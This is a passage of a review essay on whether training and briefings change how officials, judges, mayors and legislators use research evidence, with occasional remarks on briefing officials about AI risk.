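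The trained recruits were not necessarily right about Kuchlak. The benefit of deworming depends on how many children have worms, and the questionnaire gave no information about that. An official with good judgement would have wanted to know the local infection rate before applying the results of a trial from somewhere else.

Demand effects are a bigger worry. Naseer, one of the researchers, taught the workshop and received copies of the recruits' essays. After writing 3,000 words about an econometrics book, recruits could guess which answer their teachers would like. The researchers tried to counter this with a sentence recommending the computer labs "given IT is the future". Trained recruits chose deworming anyway, but some may have taken the sentence for a trick. Mehmood and colleagues also point out that the training did not raise recruits' opinion of qualitative evidence or of advice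 from senior officials. That is less convincing, because a recruit who wanted to please econometrics teachers would offer more for trials, less for correlations and the same as before for advice.

### Real budget requests and a second experiment

Decisions made at work with a real budget would be much better evidence. In slides from January 2023, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report that a year after the training, recruits who had studied econometrics were twice as likely in their official duties to recommend funding for policies backed by trial evidence, and recommended three times as much money. Their recommendations for policies without such evidence did not change.

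The phrase "policies backed by trial evidence" is broader than what the researchers measured. Of the three policies that Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) listed when they registered the study, only deworming had a trial behind it. The other two were renovating schools and renovating orphanages. The result therefore rests on deworming, and the researchers had already shown every recruit a favourable trial of it. The result suggests that the effect lasted and extended to real requests for money, but it does not show whether trained officials would look for trials on other subjects or recognise one unaided.

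Registration normally stops researchers from choosing their outcomes after seeing the results, but the team registered this study too late for that, in December 2022. Mehmood (2022) had already announced the doubled recommendations and tripled funding in an abstract for a conference that June.

The second experiment, with Pakistani tax officers, has a better design. The researchers randomly assigned officers to a course in econometrics or an unrelated subject. They then randomly sent each officer a summary of evidence that reminder letters increase tax collection, from either a randomised trial or a correlational study. If the econometrics course teaches people to weigh evidence, officers who took it should respond more to the trial than to the correlational study. The researchers planned to count the reminders each officer sent and the tax each collected, to measure the training's effect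 on both decisions and outcomes. By January 2023 they had data on 230 officers but had not analysed them, and the registry entry lists no results.

Two later trials of training for officials did not measure decisions at work. In *Strengthening Judicial Independence*, Kayani and Shah (2026) gave about 180 Pakistani judges four hours of economics training over two days in December 2025. Half the judges, chosen at random, took a multiple-choice test of "judicial rationality" before the training, and the other half took it afterwards. The researchers report a significant improvement in "at least one" of their statistical models, which is weak support, and they did not test whether it lasted. In Britain, the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report* describes a randomised trial of a course for civil service analysts. The trial's two main outcomes were confidence in teaching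 evaluation methods and the number of professional contacts.

### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

Researchers can study far more decisions by judges, because courts publish them. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) examined the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week course that ran from 1976 to 1998. Its organiser, Henry Manne, was a leading figure in law and economics, a movement that analyses legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

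The course covered judges' expenses at a beachside hotel, and they could bring their families. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later became a Supreme Court justice, called the instruction "far more intense than the Florida sun". Economists including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson lectured on property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics.

Judges were not randomly assigned to the course, so Ash and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to separate its effect from the views judges already held. Suppose a judge votes against government agencies in 40% of cases before the course and 50% after it. Over the same years, judges in the same court who attend the course at other times go from 40% to 43%. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second, or 7 percentage points. Comparing each judge with their own past removes fixed differences such as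 party or temperament, and comparing judges in the same court and year removes shifts that affect them all. Courts also assign cases to judges roughly at random, so a change in rulings is unlikely to reflect a change in the cases.

The researchers compared only judges who attended the course at some point, because the decisions of those who never attended had been following a different trend even before the course. They assumed that the year a judge attended was unrelated to changes in the judge's thinking. This assumption would fail if judges signed up because they had already become more sceptical of regulation. The admissions system reduced this risk, because more judges applied than the course could take and the organisers admitted them in order of application, so a judge could not count on getting a place straight away. A judge's party also did not predict the year of attendance.

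This defence is weaker for criminal sentences. Judges had to wait for a place from 1977 into the late 1980s, but the sentencing records begin in 1992. By then, a judge who had recently changed their mind may have been able to attend without waiting.

### What changed in court

Ash and colleagues report that after the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences.

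To measure economic language, the researchers used software to score how close the wording of each appeal court opinion was to a list of terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". The language finding is the least secure, because the effect is no longer significant when judges who never attended are added to the comparison. Those judges were picking up economic language from other sources. The findings on agencies and sentences hold when these judges are included.

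To study rulings, the researchers counted votes against the government in appeal court cases involving labour agencies or the Environmental Protection Agency. The Intercept (2018) quotes an earlier draft that described "a sharp and sudden increase" in such votes after attendance. A slow drift in a judge's opinions would not easily explain a sudden change. These rulings matter a great deal because the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of appeal court decisions.

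The main measure of sentencing was whether the judge sent the offender to prison. In an early version of the paper, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported that after the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion over sentencing in *United States v. Booker*, those who had taken the course gave sentences 20% harsher, or about ten months longer.

In a 2022 abstract, Ash and colleagues also reported more conservative decisions in economic cases and laxer enforcement of antitrust law, which restrains monopolies, but both findings are absent from the 2026 abstract. The measure of conservatism relied on researchers' labels for only 5% of cases, and they came to treat it as secondary.

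### Better judgement or an acquired ideology

Many judges thought the course had made them better at their job. Paul Michel, an appeal court judge, wrote that it gave "a principled basis for deciding close cases". Judges appointed by presidents of both parties praised it. The course stayed within mainstream economics, and Ash and colleagues argue that its rigour made the ideas persuasive. A judge who understands how a rule changes people's behaviour can foresee effects that a close reading of the statute would not reveal.

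There is also some evidence that economics training made judges' decisions sounder. Ash and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Baye and Wright, which found that parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges with this training. But losing parties might have appealed less because they expected to lose again before appeal judges who had learned the same economics. By the late 1990s, about half of appeal court cases had at least one graduate of Manne's course on the panel.

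Critics regard the course as political, as in the In These Times article *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*. The article also reports that Manne denied any direct effect on how judges decided cases. But businesses had expected to benefit. Manne recalled asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, in an appeal that focused on antitrust, and all eleven paid. The organisers did invite liberal economists, but George Priest, who taught on the course regularly, said they got topics with little political content, and he called a liberal teaching supply and demand "hardly dangerous".

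The funders' motives do not show that the teaching was wrong, and on antitrust most judges and scholars later accepted the economic approach. The sentencing result is harder to defend as better judgement. The course gave little time to criminal law, and economics has no single answer on prison. An economist could argue for harsh sentences because they deter crime when the police catch few offenders, or could equally argue for less prison because it is expensive, breaks up families and keeps people out of work. Later research suggested that swift and certain punishment may deter crime more than severe punishment. Judges who learned the older theory in the 1980s could keep applying it for decades because they serve for life.

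Law and economics teaches judges to predict what a rule will do, but it also offers them a goal, economic efficiency. Training in it could improve a judge's judgement, for example by helping them predict the effects of a pollution rule, or it could change the judge's goals, so that they care more about efficiency and less about protecting workers. Either change could lead to a vote against a labour agency, and researchers cannot tell from the court records which one did. They would need to know whether graduates ruled for an agency more often when the benefits of its rule clearly exceeded the costs, and Ash and colleagues measured only the average direction of the votes.

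Econometrics is also a school of thought, and Mehmood and colleagues describe their trial as a test of what happens when officials absorb one. In *Altruism in governance*, the same team, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, found that training Pakistan's junior ministers in a very different outlook, the usefulness of empathy, raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. It also raised their teamwork scores, which the econometrics course had not done. Able recruits seem to take up whatever an academy seriously teaches them, so a large effect is little evidence that the lesson was sound.

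The case for the econometrics course is stronger than for Manne's because it mainly taught a method, and recruits' responses depended on what they had believed before. Even so, teaching officials to prefer randomised trials could mislead those who work on AI. Nobody can run a randomised trial of losing control of an AI system, and an official who had learned to discount all other evidence would dismiss most of the evidence on that risk. A course taught by people already convinced that the risk is high could instead leave officials too ready to accept weak evidence of danger. Organisers could check for this by showing graduates some findings that should raise their estimate of a risk and others, equally strong, that should lower it. Graduates whose estimates moved much further in one direction than the other would have picked up their teachers' conclusions along with the method.

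## Showing officials research findings: Brazilian mayors and experiments on belief change

The Pakistani and American courses took weeks or months of officials' time. Simply telling officials what researchers have found about a policy, and letting them decide how to use it, would take much less time. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach in two experiments in Brazil. The first measured how officials' beliefs changed within minutes of seeing a result. The second measured what municipalities were doing one to two years after their mayors had heard some findings.

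The researchers worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association that includes over 80% of Brazil's municipalities. Brazilian mayors run preschools, primary schools and preventive health care, and collect local taxes. They have wide personal control over these areas, so a mayor who changes their mind can usually change the policy too.

### What officials would pay for a result

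The first experiment involved 764 officials from 579 municipalities. About half were mayors, and the rest were local legislators, municipal secretaries and vice-mayors. The researchers recruited them during breaks at the association's conferences in 2017 and 2018, and each official spent about half an hour in private on a tablet.

Each official first estimated how much an early childhood programme to improve cognitive skills would raise test scores in their own municipality. The average estimate was 0.42 standard deviations, though officials disagreed widely. The researchers then offered the result of one randomised trial, revealing only where it took place and how many people took part.

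Each official received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and stated the most tickets they would give up to see the result. The tablet then drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than the official's maximum, the official paid it and saw the result. A low bid could not reduce the price, so officials had no reason to understate what the result was worth to them.

The average bid was 45 tickets, which the researchers valued at about $36, or less than 1% of a mayor's monthly wage. Almost all officials (99%) bid something. They offered about 9% more for large studies than for small ones, but no more for studies from Colombia or Jamaica than for American ones. The tickets were free, so the bids show that officials were curious about the evidence but are little evidence of what they would spend from a municipal budget.

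### How far beliefs moved

The reactions of the keenest officials alone would not have represented the whole group, so the researchers set the price at zero for 80% to 90% of officials, who saw the result whatever they had bid. Everyone who saw a result then estimated the programme's effect again.

On average, officials gave about two-thirds of the weight to their prior estimate and one-third to the study when they updated. An official who had expected 0.4 and read a result of 0.7 would typically move to 0.5. Officials gave a second study less weight than the first, which is sensible because they already knew more by then.

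Officials' responses varied much more than the average suggests. 43% moved their estimates part of the way towards the study's finding, 28% did not move at all, 15% moved away from it and 13% overshot it. Some of this variation arose because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1, which hid small changes and exaggerated others. Some of those who did not move may have been very sure of their prior beliefs, but nearly all of them had been willing to pay for the result.

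Officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, but Hjort and colleagues estimate that the difference should have been much greater. The Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. If sample size were all that mattered, an official who gave the Jamaican study a third of the weight should have given the Colombian one about 84%. The officials' responses imply that they gave it about 47%.

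That comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials. They were estimating the effect in their own municipality, and a programme may work differently in Brazil than in Colombia, however many Colombian children took part in the study. An official who worried about this would have good reason not to rely mainly on the larger study. But few officials seem to have reasoned this way, since on average they treated American and Colombian evidence as equally relevant.

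The officials' final beliefs depended heavily on which study they happened to see first.

| Study | Participants | Average estimate afterwards | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 123 | 0.49 | +0.08 |
| Jamaica | 130 | 0.51 | +0.10 |
| Colombia | 1,420 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| United States | 4,667 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

All four studies were high-quality trials of similar programmes, but officials who saw the Jamaican study expected an effect nearly 50% larger than officials who saw the national American one did. A presenter could therefore raise or lower officials' estimates by choosing which true result to show them. A briefing on AI risk could sway officials in the same way if it described only one alarming incident or one reassuring test.

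### An invitation to 45 minutes on reminder letters

The second experiment took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in Brasília in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 municipalities and invited their mayors by email and text message to an optional session on raising local tax revenue. They did not invite the mayors of the other 937.

An experienced Brazilian instructor explained what an impact evaluation is and showed the mayors a sample letter reminding people to pay their taxes. The instructor then described trials of such letters. In a Peruvian trial, a simple reminder raised tax compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. The presentation lasted 30 minutes, followed by 15 minutes for questions, and the mayors left with a printed summary.

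Attendance among the invited mayors was 37.9%, which the researchers consider fairly high because some contact details were out of date and many mayors preferred to spend the time meeting other politicians.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors the researchers had invited telephoned the municipalities and reached a mayor or a tax official in 81% of them. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were using some kind of reminder. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10 percentage points. Tax officials' answers implied almost the same effect as mayors' answers, although the officials had not attended the session and had less reason to please its organisers.

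The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points, so it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. More likely than not, the session worked, but its true effect could be much smaller than 10 points.

### The effect of being invited and the effect of attending

The 10-point increase is the effect of attending, and the effect of being invited was much smaller. The researchers could not simply compare mayors who attended with those who did not, because college-educated and younger mayors were more likely to attend (by 15 and 7 points, respectively) and might have adopted reminder letters anyway.

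Instead, the researchers compared everyone they had invited, including those who never came, with everyone they had not invited. The lottery makes this a fair comparison, but the mayors who stayed away dilute the effect. To recover the effect on those who attended, the researchers divided by the difference in attendance between the groups:

Effect of attending = effect of being invited ÷ difference in attendance

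About 38 of every 100 invited mayors attended, and almost nobody attended without an invitation. The 10.3-point effect of attending therefore implies that the invitation itself raised adoption by about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3), so about four of every 100 invited mayors adopted the letters who otherwise would not have.

The 4-point effect of an invitation is more useful than the 10-point effect of attending to an organiser deciding whether to run such a session, because officials will be free to ignore the invitation. The 10-point figure applies to mayors who come when invited, and those who stayed away might have responded less if made to attend. It also assumes that an invitation has no effect on mayors who skip the session. The researchers later emailed those mayors a link to the printed summary, which few opened. If any acted on it, the effect of attending was a little below 10 points.

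### Why the mayors acted

Hjort and colleagues think the mayors acted because they learned the letters work. More than a year later, people in municipalities whose mayors had attended gave better estimates of the letters' effect. On average, they missed the 12% figure presented at the session by about a fifth less than the control group did. Tax staff also gave better estimates, so the information had probably spread within the municipality.

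But the researchers acknowledge that something other than the evidence may have persuaded the mayors. Some may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, although a third of the control group already used them. The session may also have put tax collection on the mayors' minds. In that case they might have tried other ways of raising revenue too, but the researchers found no increase in financial incentives for paying on time. This is only a partial check, because incentives cost more than letters.

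Trust in the hosts is harder to rule out as an explanation. The mayors heard about the letters at their own association's convention, in a session under the names of Columbia and Harvard. The same hosts might have been just as persuasive without presenting any evidence. The experiment had no group that heard only the recommendation, so it cannot separate the effect of the evidence from that of trust. If mayors were mainly following people they trusted, they would have been equally ready to adopt a policy that did not work.

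The mayors' decisions probably improved anyway, because several trials, two of them in Latin America, had found that the letters work. But the researchers could not observe tax compliance, so they do not know how much extra money the municipalities collected. They also do not know what the mayors lost by missing other sessions, some of which covered budgeting.

The policy was also unusually easy to adopt. Letters are cheap, provoke little opposition, and bring in revenue that mayors had told the researchers they wanted. A mayor could introduce them without winning a vote. Officials are in a similar position when they can ask an AI supplier for its safety tests before signing a contract. But a legislator considering limits on training powerful models has to persuade many colleagues to accept a costly policy that nobody has tested in a trial. The Brazilian result gives little reason to expect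 a 45-minute session to change that legislator's vote.

### Whether officials notice weak evidence

Officials need to respond to how strong a finding is as well as to what it claims. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested whether people do this at development-bank workshops and offices. About a fifth of their 400 respondents were government officials, and the others included aid agency staff and researchers. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, showing both what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw invented results with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals (ranges showing how precise an estimate is) and assigned probabilities again.

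The government officials began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, even though they were less familiar with the programmes. All the groups paid too little attention to the width of the intervals, a bias that Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. The statistical support for this bias is mixed, since only one of their three main comparisons was significant. Respondents also gave precision some weight when they divided real money between programmes, allocating 8 percentage points less to cash transfers if the intervals were wide.

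Vivalt and Coville also found that respondents gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse. In a simulation with both biases, someone who had read six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points when the evidence supported 4.1. The more serious error is that they would be too certain, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

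The finding on good news is uncertain because it depends on which people are included. The effect was clear when the researchers included people whose beliefs moved in odd ways, such as past the new result, but small and not significant among people whose beliefs moved part of the way towards it. The Brazilian officials gave almost equal weight to good and bad news. Experience did not obviously protect against either bias, since Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between officials and researchers, though with so few officials they could have missed one.

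A larger and more recent experiment suggests that officials can overlook the quality of evidence almost completely. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of hypothetical programmes, each described by up to 15 randomly varied facts. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Evidence from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group raised recommendations by 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 raised them by 3 points. Employees also rated the research as more trustworthy when the effect was large, even though its methods were no different.

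Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment by Bergan and colleagues with an apparently opposite result. They randomly assigned 232 elected US local officials to see strong or weak evidence on policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while small studies and anecdotes barely changed it.

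The two experiments differ in how much else the officials had to consider. Bergan's officials read about one policy at a time, whereas Spohn's employees had to pick out the method from a crowded table. Officials may be able to recognise good evidence but fail to use it when they also have to weigh costs and politics, as they usually do at work. Alternatively, Bergan's strong messages may have been more persuasive for other reasons, because they used real sources that differed in more than quality. Both samples were made up of people who chose to answer an email, and only 0.7% of those whom Spohn and colleagues contacted did so.

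### Presenting the same facts more clearly

Presenting results differently can reduce some of these errors. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, Vivalt and Coville described each study's precision by either its confidence interval or the equivalent sample size, and asked the workers what they would pay for the result. Someone who used the information perfectly would have paid 40 tokens for the most precise study and 5 for the least precise. Workers who saw confidence intervals hardly distinguished them, offering 22 and 17. Those who saw sample sizes did a little better, offering 26 and 15.

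An official reading an AI safety test could use the number of trials in the same way. If a model behaves safely in all of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 2,000 safe trials, that upper limit falls to 0.15%, although the testers observed no failures in either case.

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, studied a related problem, that officials value programmes too similarly when their benefits differ greatly. In 2021, 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies took part in the experiment, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Each employee read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and stated the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. The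 programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed the outcome that ultimately mattered or only an intermediate one.

The elasticity was 0.33, so a 1% increase in a programme's impact raised the employees' valuation by only 0.33%, and doubling the impact raised it by about 26%. When employees saw two similar programmes side by side, the elasticity rose by 0.26, and doubling the impact raised the valuation by about 50%. Toma and Bell also tested an impact calculator, which converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. The calculator raised the elasticity by 0.20, although employees could have worked out the yearly cost per person themselves.

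Employees may have had good reasons not to value programmes in strict proportion to their impact. For instance, launching any programme can have political value. But neither aid gave them new facts about a programme, so Toma and Bell argue that much of their insensitivity to impact came from the difficulty of the calculation. Displaying two programmes together may also have hinted that the numbers ought to matter, but a committee comparing two real proposals would benefit from the same hint. The aids made employees both more attentive to the evidence and more certain of their valuations, whereas attention and confidence did not rise together in the Sydney trial.

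A briefing on AI could easily use side-by-side comparison, showing officials a proposal for incident reporting next to one for outside testing, with the costs of each and the harms it is meant to prevent. A calculator would be riskier because it needs reliable figures for how much harm each proposal would prevent. Nobody has those figures for the most serious AI risks, so a calculator would make a guess look precise.

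### Policy briefs and readers without a firm view

Most organisations send out a policy brief, a short summary of research for busy readers. Masset, Gaarder and colleagues (2013), in *What is the impact of a policy brief?*, randomly assigned readers to different versions of a brief on agricultural programmes or to a control group. The brief helped some readers without an opinion to form one, but there was no evidence that it changed the beliefs of readers who already had one. The different versions had similar effects on beliefs, but the messenger affected what readers intended to do afterwards, according to IDS's *Exploring the impact of research communications*.

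The researchers emailed 75,000 people and about 1% responded, according to the World Bank's *Do policy briefs change beliefs*. Research to Action (2012) describes the readers as self-selected, highly educated and already interested in the topic. They may have had sound reasons for their views, in which case a short summary should not have moved them far.

The Brazilian officials also had prior beliefs, yet most changed their estimates. One likely reason is that each had just written down a number and then saw a researcher's number on the same scale, so the gap was obvious. Someone who only reads a brief can miss that its findings differ from what they believe. Asking officials for their own estimate before showing them a finding would take almost no effort.

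The result for undecided readers is a concern for AI because many officials are new to the subject. The first briefing they receive may form their opinion, and if that briefing is wrong, their opinion may be hard to correct with later ones.

### Motivated reasoning among politicians

All of this assumes that officials want to know the answer. In motivated reasoning, people look harder for faults in evidence when they dislike its conclusion. Politicians might be especially prone to this because they have made public commitments and belong to parties.

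For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), Lee surveyed state and local policymakers across the US and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats, but policymakers moved towards the evidence in both cases. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reran the analysis on Lee's data in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and reproduced the results almost perfectly.

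Movement towards unwelcome evidence is encouraging, but it does not rule out some resistance. People who dislike a finding often start further from it, so they can move a long way and still give it too little weight. If everyone gives a new finding a third of the weight, someone who starts 30 points away will move 10 points, and someone who starts 6 points away will move 2. If people resisted findings they disliked, they would close a smaller share of the gap than others did. Hjort and colleagues ran a similar test in Brazil and found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their prior beliefs.

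Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, based on experiments with 954 Danish politicians. They asked the politicians to read simple figures on user satisfaction with two providers of a service, such as two schools. Some saw neutral labels, while others learned that one provider was public and the other private. The politicians often misread the figures when these contradicted their views on private provision. Giving them more evidence increased the influence of their prior attitudes, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

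These results can be reconciled, because the politicians had different tasks. Lee gave respondents the experts' conclusion, which left little to interpret, while the Danish politicians had to draw their own from figures. A reader who prefers one answer has more chances to go wrong when interpreting figures, and additional figures give that reader more to choose from. Lee's respondents may also have repeated what they had just read because it was the obvious answer to the next question.

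The subject probably matters too. Whether the state or private companies should run public services is a major left-right dispute, and a Danish politician may have campaigned on it. Early childhood programmes and reminder letters are not major partisan disputes in Brazil. But politics does not prevent evidence from persuading people in every partisan debate, and its influence can vary within a single study. In Bergan's experiment, conservatives found even strong evidence on cash assistance less persuasive, but on two of the four policies ideology made little difference to how officials rated the evidence. An experiment that gave the same politicians both formats on the same subjects could show how much each explanation contributes.

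Many officials may still be open to evidence about AI risk, but this could change as parties and companies take firmer positions. An official who has argued for strict rules might welcome news of a dangerous model, while one who has promised to attract AI companies might look for reasons to dismiss it. A course might limit this bias by withholding information, as the neutral labels did in the Danish experiment. Officials could judge how convincing a safety test is before learning which company's model it examined and whether the model passed.

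## Field experiments in American legislatures, including one on AI

Most experiments on belief change measure how officials answer a questionnaire. Legislators also leave a public record of the bills they write and support, so researchers can check whether better information changes what they do. Two sets of experiments in American legislatures used that record, one on child and family policy and the other on veterans. A third experiment was about AI, but it measured only how legislators responded to an email.

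### Matching researchers with congressional offices

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, based at Pennsylvania State University, connects congressional staff with academics who study the subjects the staff are working on. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 test of the program that randomly assigned both the 96 congressional offices and the 226 researchers taking part.

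A policy associate first met each office's staff and asked about their goals and what evidence they needed. Meanwhile, the researchers learned how Congress works, how to explain research to staff and how to avoid lobbying. The associate then matched researchers to the office's needs and arranged a meeting. Staff could ask for a fact sheet, a speaker at a briefing, or comments on a draft bill. The associates resembled the knowledge brokers in the Canadian trial, but they started from each office's existing work. An earlier pilot had shown real demand for this help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten offices made 79 requests, and about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering them.

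Offices in the control group received publicly available research materials, so the trial tested whether personal matching works better than sending documents. Over six months, the two groups introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. Supported offices were no more likely than the others to introduce a bill on children and families, but they were more likely to introduce one that contained language about research.

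The size of that difference is unclear. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the supported offices introduced such a bill, which could mean 23 percentage points or a relative increase of 23%. About 65% of all offices introduced one. If the groups were equal in size, the first reading would mean about 77% of supported offices against 54% of the others, and the second about 72% against 58%. Two of the researchers, writing for Issues in Science and Technology in 2023, called the difference statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*. That fits the larger gap better, because with fewer than 100 offices the smaller one could fairly easily arise by chance.

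Coders counted references to studies, statistics and published findings, but also calls for new research. A bill ordering a department to study foster care would count even if its sponsor had read nothing on the subject. The coders did not assess whether the research was sound or whether the bill described it correctly.

### Why a bill cites research

A bill's final text rarely shows whether research shaped its content (instrumental use) or the sponsor added the research later as support (tactical use).

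The trial's survey of staff does not resolve this. Staff in supported offices rated the value of research for understanding issues 7% higher than staff in control offices did (p = 0.04), but the groups' ratings of its value for developing policy and for persuading others did not differ significantly. The first result is weak, since a strict correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below 0.017. Staff who had just received free help from researchers may also have felt some obligation to speak well of research.

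Scott and colleagues write that they found no evidence of an increase in tactical use. However, the survey asked how much offices valued tactical use, not how often they practised it. A legislative assistant can think persuasion is a poor reason to cite research and still add a helpful statistic before a bill is introduced.

Sponsors may also believe that citing research helps a bill pass. *Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states* (Buttikofer, 2026) describes a Penn State study of 27,703 state bills on child abuse and neglect. Bills that became law were 25% to 27% more likely to contain research language, and the study's first author suggested that including research may increase a bill's chances. But bills with more sponsors, or with sponsors from both parties, also contained research language more often, so broad political support could explain both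 the language and the success.

Researchers could learn more by comparing drafts from before and after a meeting. For example, a researcher might tell an office drafting a bill on AI incident reporting that its definition of an incident would miss models that break out of a test environment. Research has changed the policy if the office then rewrites the definition, but probably not if the office only adds three citations to the opening paragraph.

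### Counting research language in social media posts

The researchers had also planned to study members' official statements and social media posts, according to their funding proposal, published by the William T. Grant Foundation (2023). They studied social media in a later trial with state legislators on health committees, which Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) describe in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*. Between March 2020 and March 2021, researchers sent 3,034 legislators and their staff up to 75 emails, each linking to a short fact sheet on a subject such as mask wearing or substance use. Recipients could reply directly to the researcher. A control group of 1,016 legislators received no emails.

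The legislators who received emails published 24% more posts about COVID-19 that used research language (95% interval 4% to 48%). The increase was small in absolute terms. About 70% of all the legislators published no such posts. The researchers attribute 789 extra posts to the programme, or roughly one for every four legislators who received the emails.

The researchers searched posts for about 200 phrases, such as "data shows" and "risk factors", but did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who wrote "data shows masks are useless" would have counted as using research. The emails also reduced posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. The abstract gives the reduction as 31%, but the estimated ratio of 0.31 means it was 69%. Perhaps legislators who were regularly sent fact sheets saw less need for more studies. That could be a problem on AI, where an official with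 good judgement would often find the evidence too thin and ask for more.

A larger trial, which Penn State University registered as *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use in State Policy*, is testing the Research-to-Policy Collaboration in 30 state legislatures. Trained coders will read 150 of the bills to identify what legislators used research for. This should be more informative than counting phrases, though the coders will still be judging finished text.

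### Briefing legislators on particular bills

A legislator's support for a bill is closer to a decision than the bill's wording is. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) tests whether briefings changed that support. Zelizer ran the experiment while working in a state legislature for a caucus, an informal group of legislators with a shared interest. Zelizer does not name the state but calls it Southern in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*.

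The Veterans Caucus gave Zelizer 16 bills and access to 76 legislators. Zelizer randomly chose four bills for each legislator and explained them in a private meeting, leaving a short printed report. All but two of the legislators received their briefing in person. One report covered a bill to stop military training courses from counting towards a public scholarship's credit-hour limit. It set out the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost, which was more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

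The main outcome was cosponsorship, in which legislators publicly add their names to a colleague's bill. Each legislator received briefings on some bills but not others, so Zelizer could compare 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing to 912 without one. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others.

Briefings could have raised cosponsorship just by reminding legislators that a bill existed. Zelizer checked this by comparing bills that reached the floor, which every legislator would have heard of, with the rest. The effect was about the same for both groups (5.8 and 5.2 percentage points, respectively), so the content of the briefings probably mattered too. The check is imperfect because legislators don't always pay attention during floor debates.

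The average also includes an exception, a bill with a serious drafting error that Zelizer's briefings criticised. Among legislators who had not heard the criticism, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Both figures were about 16 percentage points lower among those who had. These percentages imply that 16 of the 21 briefed legislators voted for the bill, compared with 51 of the other 55. The main result is stronger without this bill, which attracted almost half of all the cosponsorships in the experiment. Legislators cosponsored about 10% of the remaining bills they were briefed on and under 4% of those they were not.

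Zelizer finds the response to the flawed bill reassuring, because legislators seem to have considered whether a proposal was good policy. But the sponsor had corrected the error and then called for cosponsors on the floor before legislators voted, so some briefed legislators seem to have withheld support from a sound bill because of a fault it no longer had. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since the briefed group had only 21 legislators and Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact. Still, anyone who briefs legislators on an AI bill should plan to contact them again when it is amended.

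### Who responded to the briefings

The briefings had the most effect on legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor, and little or no effect on those who rarely did. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, concludes that "information caused polarization", because likely supporters became open supporters while likely opponents did not change their positions.

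This could mean that legislators trusted the information only when it favoured a sponsor they liked. It could also mean that everyone's opinion of a bill improved equally. Cosponsorship is a yes-or-no choice, so a small improvement would persuade only those who were already close to signing. If legislators were learning which bills suited their own aims, the briefings improved their judgement even while widening the gap between the two sides.

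Veterans' policy in this state was also an unusually good subject for a briefing. Few people opposed the bills, and the legislature had no standing committee on veterans. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups, so a one-page report had little competition. A legislator considering an AI bill is likely to hear from companies, campaigners and academics, each with their own report, so one more briefing would probably have less effect.

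### Cues from colleagues

Legislators cannot study every bill, so they often follow colleagues they trust, which political scientists call taking a cue. Zelizer repeated the experiment a year later with 81 legislators and 16 new bills, and used data from both years to test whether briefings spread between legislators who shared an office. The table shows the estimated effects on cosponsorship, relative to pairs of officemates in which neither had heard about the bill.

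| Who received the briefing | Effect on a legislator's cosponsorship (standard error) |
|---|---|
| The legislator only | +4.5 points (1.9) |
| The officemate only | +3.5 points (1.6) |
| Both | +11.8 points (2.9) |

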